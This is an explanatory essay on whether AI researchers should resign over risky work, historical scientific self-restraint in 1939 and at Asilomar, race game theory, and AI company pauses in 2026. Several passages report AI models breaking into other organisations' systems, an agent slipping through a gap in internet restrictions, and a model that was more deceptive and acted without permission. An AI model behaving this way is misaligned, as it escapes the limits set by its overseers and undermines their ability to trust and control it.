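Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on everyone's well-being, seems to require George to accept, since his family would have money and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thought many people would wonder whether this could be the right answer. In his view, each person is specially responsible for what he himself does. He argued that requiring George to drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best results attacks his integrity, because it treats him as a mere channel for producing those results.

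Jonathan Glover defended more of the utilitarian reasoning in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He separated two excuses that people often confuse. One is that my contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from every villager. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that even a tiny contribution to a harm counts. This is a good answer to an engineer who says she wrote only a few lines of a dangerous system.

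The other excuse is that someone else would make the same contribution. Glover thought this could be a real reason, because if it is true, a refusal may not prevent the harm. But he thought people use it too easily because they forget the side effects. A refusal may encourage others to refuse, and taking the job may make the next compromise easier. He was suspicious of people who cared more about their own moral purity than about what happened to others.

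### Ten days, nine days and a safeguard

Suppose a researcher would speed up a risky AI project by ten days, and her successor would speed it up by nine. If she leaves, the project finishes only one day later than if she had stayed, so she would be wrong to credit her resignation with a ten-day delay.

The result depends on who replaces her and whether anyone leaves with her. The table assumes that each of her colleagues also speeds up the project by ten days and that their contributions simply add up.

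| What happens after she resigns | Delay caused |
|---|---|
| A successor who is almost as good speeds up the project by nine days | 1 day |
| A much weaker successor speeds it up by four days | 6 days |
| The company cannot fill the post | 10 days |
| A good successor replaces her, but two colleagues also leave and the company cannot replace them | 21 days |

Now suppose she would try to build a safeguard that her successor would not, such as a reliable stop command. If her successor is good, resigning delays the work by only a day and gives up the chance of getting the safeguard. If the safeguard would reduce the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, and she has a one-in-five chance of persuading her managers to let her build it, staying reduces the risk by an average of a fifth of a percentage point. She should then leave only if a day's delay, together with any other benefits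 of leaving, would reduce the risk by more than that.

Nobody can measure these quantities so precisely, but the example shows which facts matter. The difference between her and her replacement matters more than her seniority. If she joins a competitor, she may speed up its project instead, and if her replacement comes from a competitor, that company slows down somewhat.

The last row of the table also shows why collective refusal can succeed when individual refusal does not. If ten qualified people are looking for work, a company can replace any one researcher who leaves but not fifty who leave together, even though "someone else will do it" can be true of each of them. A researcher who would achieve nothing by leaving alone could therefore promise to leave if enough colleagues did the same. The signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" told each other where they stood but made no such promise,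 so the companies could sign their deals without knowing whether anyone would leave.

### What the calculation leaves out

Senior researchers are harder to replace than junior ones, so their departure should cause more delay. But they are also more likely to be able to build a safeguard. Seniority therefore makes both resigning and staying more consequential, but it doesn't determine which is better. If Jakub Pachocki had resigned from OpenAI in 2024 over some other dispute, the company might have lost a strong advocate of leaving its models' reasoning unsupervised.

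A resignation also sends a signal, which may matter more than the lost labour. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and was probably not very difficult to replace, but he got senators talking about extinction. Leike was far more senior but reached a small fraction of Coxon's audience. A researcher who plans to resign therefore shouldn't count on being heard, and should ask whether leaving would still make sense if hardly anyone noticed. The signal is also weaker if she cannot explain why she left, as many people leaving OpenAI could not under the non-disparagement terms it used until 2024.

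Influence from inside is just as uncertain. Google's ethics review may have kept the company out of the drone contest, but Turner failed to stop the Pentagon deal. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had chosen to work inside a frontier developer, and the company ended their influence there by dismissing them. Anyone who stays to be useful later is betting that her employer will still be willing to listen when it matters.

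Staying can also change a person's standards. AI companies can lower their own standards step by step, as NASA and Thiokol did with the O-rings. In eight years, Google went from a ban on weapons work to a contract without a veto. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a safety commitment that had not depended on what its competitors did. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the things they had pushed to improve might now help to harm people. A researcher can protect herself a little by writing down, before she takes the job, what would make her leave, and showing it to someone outside the company who will remind her.

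George would help by doing the work slowly, whereas an AI researcher usually has to do excellent work before anyone gives her authority over a design. She has to accept the ten days of acceleration to gain that influence. If she does poor work on purpose, she deceives her employer and will probably lose the authority she stayed to get.

Integrity gives a researcher a reason to refuse even if the calculation favours staying. Michael Davis's account of whistleblowing rests on a similar idea, that a person answers for wrongdoing that her own work supports. Glover's suspicion has some force where refusing would leave other people in more danger, but much less where the benefits of staying are speculative, as they usually are. It seems reasonable to let a researcher refuse work that she believes is seriously wrong, even when a calculation that includes her influence slightly favours staying. Her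 colleagues don't all have to refuse too, since they may honestly disagree about whether the work is wrong.

The people most convinced by the replaceability argument, that "someone worse would do it", often profit from it. A researcher who accepts it can keep an interesting job, a high salary and equity that may be worth millions, while feeling that she is protecting the public. Companies reason the same way. Marks listed fear of less responsible competitors among the reasons that developers keep building. If two rivals each believe the other is less responsible, both go faster, even though at least one of them is wrong.

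A researcher can test her motives by asking what she has done in the past year that her likely replacement would not have done. If she cannot name a safeguard, a delayed release or a corrected test result, she is probably just doing the job. She might also ask whether she would take the same job for half the pay.

### The best case for staying and the best case for leaving

The case for staying is strongest for a system architect who has a specific safeguard to build, enough authority to build it, and a likely successor who would not build it. If she resigned, the project would go ahead almost as fast with less protection. She has decided in advance what would make her leave. She also says publicly what she believes about the risks, as Hubinger and Marks did, so that her presence does not reassure outsiders more than it should.

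Leaving is most clearly right when a researcher has tried and failed to change the design, and her remaining work mostly makes the system more powerful. The case for leaving is stronger if the company uses her reputation to persuade the public that its work is safe. She should leave with others if she can, explain why without revealing anything dangerous, and avoid taking the same work to a competitor. Coxon had little authority to lose and said he wanted different conditions across the industry, which he could not have created by staying at Anthropic. His case for leaving was strong even though neither company is known to have changed course because he left.

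## Two attempts at self-restraint by scientists: nuclear fission in 1939 and gene splicing in 1975

Coxon accepted that his resignation alone would not slow his competitors, and wanted them to hold back together. Physicists tried to agree on a similar restraint in 1939, when some of them feared that their results would help Germany build an atomic bomb, but the attempt collapsed within weeks. In 1974 biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different species asked each other to pause some of their experiments, which led to safety rules.

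### Why the number of neutrons mattered

At the end of 1938 scientists discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. If the split also releases neutrons, these can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Many neutrons escape or are absorbed by other atoms, so whether the reaction sustains itself depends on how many each fission releases.

Suppose 60% of the neutrons are lost without causing another fission. If each fission releases two neutrons, it causes 0.8 further fissions on average, and the reaction dies out. With 2.5 neutrons it causes exactly one, and the reaction continues steadily, as in a power station. With 3.5 it causes 1.4, and the reaction grows very fast.

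Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and that secrecy was alien to science. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that their doubts were reasonable, because nobody yet knew of a nuclear reaction that would do what Szilard needed.

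In early 1939, after the discovery of fission, Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10% and called it remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

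### Why Joliot's group published

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team was about to look for the same neutrons. Their letters and cables show that this first approach was tentative. Szilard warned of bombs, said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to withhold results, and promised to cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French team published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

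The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. German troops had just occupied most of what remained of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to keep the results secret. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and had *Physical Review* delay the papers. When he heard that the French had published, he saw nothing left to protect. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought Joliot would eventually have to cooperate, because the Americans could read his results while he could not read theirs.

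On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist working with Szilard, cabled a specific plan to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

By then the scheme had a good deal of support. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft backed it in Britain, and a rival group in Washington promised to withhold its future results. John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, also joined. Niels Bohr agreed to go along, though he doubted that a bomb was feasible or that secrecy would work.

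Joliot's team replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, since the American press had already reported similar results from Washington. This was a misunderstanding, because the Washington group had seen only a few neutrons that came out seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this the next day, but Joliot answered that he would publish anyway.

Weart drew on the team's later recollections to explain why. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the credit, and with it the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected privately circulated copies of papers to reach Germany. A bomb seemed remote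 to them because they imagined it would take tons of ordinary uranium.

On 19 April Joliot wrote that he accepted the principle, but that an agreement had to cover every laboratory likely to work on the question. The condition was fair, but his own laboratory was the most important one still outside the agreement.

Three days later the journal *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Official research followed in both countries.

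Columbia published too. George Pegram, who ran its physics department, took some time to decide, and did so partly because Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results. Szilard himself had told the physicist, under a promise of secrecy. In both Paris and New York, people who might have withheld their results wrongly believed the work was no longer secret.

### How American journals came to withhold results

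After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. In April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, but the government itself would impose none.

Szilard wanted secrecy and had already asked *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also wanted the government to pay for the research, and he was using the paper to put pressure on Washington. His friend Albert Einstein wrote a letter, which an adviser passed to President Roosevelt, warning that the paper would be published unless somebody delayed it.

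That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and carbon turned out to be suitable. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and chose heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. No one can know, but the figure would at least have given the Germans a reason to check their own.

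In May Louis Turner of Princeton asked Szilard about a paper Turner had written. Without realizing it, Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element now called plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that route, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Szilard could not write to everyone who might make such a mistake.

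Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed a more reliable method, a committee to review papers before publication. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history, dates his proposal to April 1940, while Weart places it around the beginning of June. When editors doubted whether a paper on fission was safe to print, they sent it to Breit, who circulated it among a subcommittee and told the editors its decision. Breit promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates. They did so in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

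Smyth calls the arrangement purely voluntary and very successful. It was voluntary for the editors, but an author whose paper they withheld had little choice. Breit had advantages that Szilard had lacked in 1939. France was falling to the German army, and Breit worked through the National Research Council, an established scientific body. He even left Szilard off his list of correspondents because, as he later told Weart (1975) in *Gregory Breit*, some people were prejudiced against Szilard.

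These physicists withheld publications, but hardly anyone held back research. Wellerstein told Grace that the journals' secrecy became civilian government secrecy and then, by 1943, the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb. The people who began the secrecy expected it to be temporary. The episode is good evidence that scientists can keep information from an enemy, but little evidence that they will refrain from making a weapon.

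### Joseph Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the project's laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British team. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In the *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, he recalls General Leslie Groves, the project's head, saying over dinner that March that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then on the Allied side. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

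Other scientists had also joined because of Germany, and Rotblat later asked why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of his colleagues were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb. The project tested one in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. One physicist was easy to replace in such a large project. Rotblat also could not persuade others to follow him, because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to explain why he was leaving. He agreed to say instead that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland and did not survive the war.

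Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown that the British partly pushed Rotblat out. French scientists on the project wanted to go home and see Joliot, by then a known Communist, which alarmed Groves. This gave the head of the British team a reason to remove anyone who was not British, and Rotblat had kept his Polish nationality. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also finds that Rotblat's papers contradict parts of his account.

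The historian Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's article, points out that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner with Groves. Rotblat said in a 1998 interview that until late 1944 he could not rule out Germany finding a shortcut. His reasons could have been sincere even if his departure also suited the British.

After Hiroshima, Rotblat resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons, and later moved into medical physics. In 1955 he signed a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Einstein on the danger of nuclear war. From 1957 he helped run the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to reduce that danger. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) describes how he used the conferences to press for arms control agreements. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The conferences' effect on government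 policy is hard to measure, but they gave him a chance to influence other scientists that he never had at Los Alamos.

### The pause on gene splicing

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA technology, lets biologists join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that a harmless strain might acquire dangerous genes, escape the laboratory and infect people.

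In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to bacterial DNA. The committee also called for an international meeting, which took place on 24–27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). About 140 people attended, most of them biologists.

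The participants agreed to let most of the work resume behind suitable barriers. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out two principles: researchers should make containment an essential part of an experiment's design, and they should match its effectiveness to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The table gives examples.

| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
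|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that may produce a fine spray |
| Moderate | Copying uncharacterised primate DNA in bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the room, bacteria that multiply poorly outside a laboratory |
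| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to a useful antibiotic | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |
| Too high for existing facilities | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | Postpone the experiment |

The participants trusted biological barriers most, meaning bacteria too delicate to survive in nature. They expected these bacteria to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude and agreed to share them freely. A weakened strain would give some protection even if someone broke a flask, but the participants insisted that researchers test each strain before relying on it.

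These rules were a stopgap until governments wrote their own. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines modelled on them in June 1976. Scientists who took NIH money had to comply or risk losing it, but private companies that paid for their own research did not have to follow the guidelines.

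That gap was significant because the participants at Asilomar had warned that serious problems might arise when industry, medicine and agriculture used the technique on a large scale. They had also wanted to postpone any experiment with more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product, and a commercial manufacturer might easily exceed that volume.

### Why one agreement failed and the others held

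The damage one defector could do mattered more to the outcome than the number of people involved. In early 1939 only two groups, in Paris and New York, were doing the crucial experiment, while the biologists had to persuade laboratories in many countries. But once the French published the number of neutrons released per fission, everyone else's silence was nearly useless. If one biologist had ignored the pause, the others would still have reduced the danger by doing fewer risky experiments.

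Both groups had rivals, but the physicists' rivalry was harder to manage. Weisskopf's scheme protected the credit for a discovery but not the funding that might follow, and Joliot could not be sure his competitors would wait. The biologists could meet and agree on terms for all of them. They also had no enemy who would gain a weapon if they waited, and they had little income to lose because the technique had no practical application yet.

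The biologists also gave up less by waiting. Their pause covered only some experiments, and seven months after the letter they had a way to resume most of the work. The physicists in 1939 had to wait until they were sure that publication would do no harm, which might have taken years. By 1940 physicists found delay easier to accept, because many of those in America were moving into war work and had fewer papers to publish.

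Neither the physicists of 1939 nor the biologists of 1974 had inspectors. Anyone could spot a forbidden fission paper once a journal published it, but by then the information was public. A biologist who broke the pause would have had to publish to get any credit, which would have revealed the breach. This gave academic scientists a reason to comply, but it would not have exposed a company that kept its experiments secret.

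The rules carried penalties only after they passed to bodies that controlled something researchers needed. In 1940 journal editors controlled publication, and from 1976 the NIH controlled grants. This gave both a power over dissenting researchers that Szilard never had. In effect, these two lasting arrangements made voluntary restraint closer to mandatory, though only for people who needed an American journal or federal money.

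Asilomar's critics have good reason to question who wrote the rules. Most of the people at the conference were biologists, many of whom wanted to use the technique, and they treated the issue mainly as one of laboratory safety. They also lacked some relevant expertise: the conference statement admits that molecular biologists do not usually study how bacteria infect people or survive in the wild, and that they would need help from scientists who do. But the participants did restrict their own work, and outsiders would have struggled to write such detailed rules without them. Still, it would have been better to give outsiders a larger share of the decision.

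The hazards that the biologists feared largely failed to appear, and the NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s. The precautions may have prevented some accidents, but the technique remained safe as the rules loosened and its use spread, so the early fears were probably exaggerated. The pause was still reasonable, although some people conclude that it was unnecessary. LeMessurier was likewise right to reinforce the Citicorp tower, even if later wind calculations suggest that it was in less danger than he feared. The biologists knew how little they knew, and they planned to start with strict standards and relax them if the risks proved smaller.

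## The Pacing the Frontier letter and the problem of slowing down alone

AI companies have much more to lose by waiting than the biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974, who had little income at stake. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help make a slowdown possible. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development across companies or countries.

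### What the signers asked for

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints the short letter in full. The signers write that AI could make the future much better but might not. They say the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and they see a real risk that AI's abilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control. Society may therefore need a way to gain time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the technical or political tools to set a pace for everyone. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

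Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but did not want a pause. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they took no position on when that should happen.

That summer, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had broken into other organisations' systems.

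*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list posted on the first day, shows 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Of the signers, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the first evening with LinkedIn staff numbers and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. LinkedIn's numbers are rough, but the differences are large. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was missing.

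The signers were unusually senior. They included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, the top scientists at Anthropic and Meta, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hardly anyone has more say over how frontier AI systems work. If they doubt that they can slow down alone, a junior researcher has little chance of doing so.

But they risked little by signing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A signer could go back to work the next day and build the next model as fast as before. Jacob Coxon, who also signed, resigned from Anthropic six weeks later.

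### A game in which racing always pays

Axios compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, two companies each decide whether to hold back until their safeguards are ready or to race ahead.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
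| **A races** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Company A does not know what Company B will do. If B holds back, A gets 7 by racing and only 5 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and loses 1 by holding back. Racing is better by 2 in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have gotten 5 by holding back. This can happen even if neither company is greedy and both understand the danger.

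Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 3 on racing. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 5 by holding back. If B races, A loses 2 by racing and only 1 by holding back. Holding back is now better by 1 in both cases, so both companies do it and neither pays the penalty. So a company can sensibly ask for a penalty on its own conduct, as long as its rival faces the same one.

The penalty only works if inspectors can tell who is racing. If the penalty is 3 and they catch a racing company half the time, the company expects to lose 1.5, which is less than the 2 it gains, so racing is again the better choice. To deter racing, inspectors would have to catch more than two-thirds of the companies that race. A bigger penalty could make up for weaker inspection up to a point, but a company that hopes to win an overwhelming lead may not worry much about fines.

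The result is less bleak if the companies play many times. Suppose each holds back for as long as the other does, and races forever once the other has raced. A company that breaks the truce gains 2 once and then loses 4 in every later round. Keeping the truce is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one in three. Voluntary restraint could then work, but each company still has to see what the other is doing. And a company that expects automated research to settle the race may think there will be no later round.

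The result also changes if racing alone is dangerous for the racer. If the lone racer's payoff falls from 7 to 4, each company does best by holding back if it trusts the other to do the same, but it still races if it expects the other to race. Reliable inspection could then be enough without a fine, because the companies need reassurance more than punishment. Many of the letter's signers probably see their situation this way, since an AI that nobody can control would also harm the company that built it.

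### What the race model adds

In that game both players are identical and have only two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses any safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

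The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind at all, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, and the more it dislikes its rivals, the more it gains. The extra danger only matters to it if it wins, which happens less often when there are more teams. Each team therefore settles on a safety level of

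maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

or on full safety if this comes to more than 1. With a maximum capability of 1, two teams with full enmity each choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas with a maximum capability of 1.

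| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capabilities | If each knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely in every column. Surprisingly, more information about the teams' capabilities also raises the risk. A team that knows it is weak has to cut its safety to have any chance of winning. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it can be only as safe as its lead allows. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

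This complicates the case for transparency. Inspectors who check whether a company follows a rule may also reveal how close its rivals are. It would be safer for them to report whether the company complied without disclosing how capable its unreleased models are.

The percentages mean little, because the model has no regulator or agreements and assumes a single winner. They also depend on the maximum capability chosen for the table. If skill mattered more relative to cutting corners, every figure above zero would be lower. But the model does explain why a company that cares about safety might still cut corners on it when a rival is close behind.

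### What the companies promised

In policies that date from 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to hold back under certain conditions. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic had committed to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities got too far ahead of what the company could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back regardless of what its competitors did.

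OpenAI (2023) called its policy, the Preparedness Framework, "a living document". At first the company said it would not release any model that posed more than a medium risk. Fortune (2025) reported that a new version would let OpenAI consider releasing even a model with a "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. But the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* also required safeguards during development once a model reached the Critical threshold, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it.

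Each company came to make some of its restraint depend on what its competitors did. This is understandable, since a company that holds back alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. A conditional promise could even help if companies are willing to hold back but need reassurance that others will too. But each company judges for itself whether a rival has released something comparable, and a company that is falling behind has a strong incentive to decide that a rival has.

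A policy also needs people to apply it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Outsiders could not easily tell who was right.

### The pauses of 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point, and that it had never before paused any development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the models it planned to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold, and much of the work on Astra had to wait for safer computer systems.

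OpenAI used the time to isolate its experiments from the internet and from each other, and to monitor far more of them. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical limit, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. A company could hardly keep devoting that much computing power to monitoring if its competitors did not.

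The pause was brief, and by the end of August OpenAI was training an even more powerful model. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and the company released it two days later with extra safeguards. By then it had begun to rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it did so because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds mostly drawn up in 2023. New evidence can justify new rules, but it is awkward for a company to rewrite a promise just as the promise begins to constrain it.

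In September an OpenAI agent got through a gap that remained in the company's internet restrictions after the first pause, and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused training on its most capable models. The next week it cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Mowshowitz describes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to proceed without permission. Altman said it would not have been good for users. The decision made commercial sense as well as being cautious, so it is weaker evidence of restraint than a pause that only costs money.

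By 18 November the company had cut its frontier training off from the live internet altogether. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says each model must now pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. But smaller experiments continued, so the company would recover some of the lost time.

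*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a more advanced model before using it for research that improves later ones. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (The National, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests roughly how much longer a company will wait when its competitors have to wait too.

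These pauses improved security at both companies, and testing kept one badly behaved model away from the public. It is much less clear whether they slowed the industry. Each company chose how long to wait and when to start again, and no competitor is known to have waited with it. OpenAI was in the same position as company A in the game. It later said that its pause had hurt it competitively, and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports.

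### The case for leaders going first

Amodei gives the best defence of voluntary restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he describes a "Race to the Top" in which a careful company makes others more careful. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press can have a similar effect, and that this works best when the careful company is in the lead.

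Recent events give him some support. Altman soon matched Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the blogger Alberto, and the White House later encouraged similar steps across the industry. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of a lead. Precautions that require little sacrifice can spread by example, but companies most need a guarantee about their rivals when the sacrifice is large.

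Restraint can also give researchers more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can learn from them, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is a good reason to want more time now, though six weeks is much less than a year or two.

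In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) asks why Amodei should set the pace at all. He agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, the public did not choose him. That is an argument against letting a few chief executives set the speed for everyone, but not against Anthropic delaying its own model.

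### Too weak, or too useful to incumbents

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of very advanced AI, welcomed the letter but thought it far too weak. In his view, experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. He doubted that security measures or oversight could contain self-improving machines, and thought the signers should have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control.

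Mowshowitz agreed that the letter should have been able to say this, but thought far fewer people would have signed it if it had used the word "stop". The letter's warning is milder than what some of its signers believe. Evan Hubinger, who signed it, was far blunter about extinction when he supported Coxon in September. The letter's request is easier to defend, because enforcing a complete stop would also require a way to check who was still training. Soares's strongest point is that if automated research is as close as the signers think, an effort that only begins to develop the tools may finish too late.

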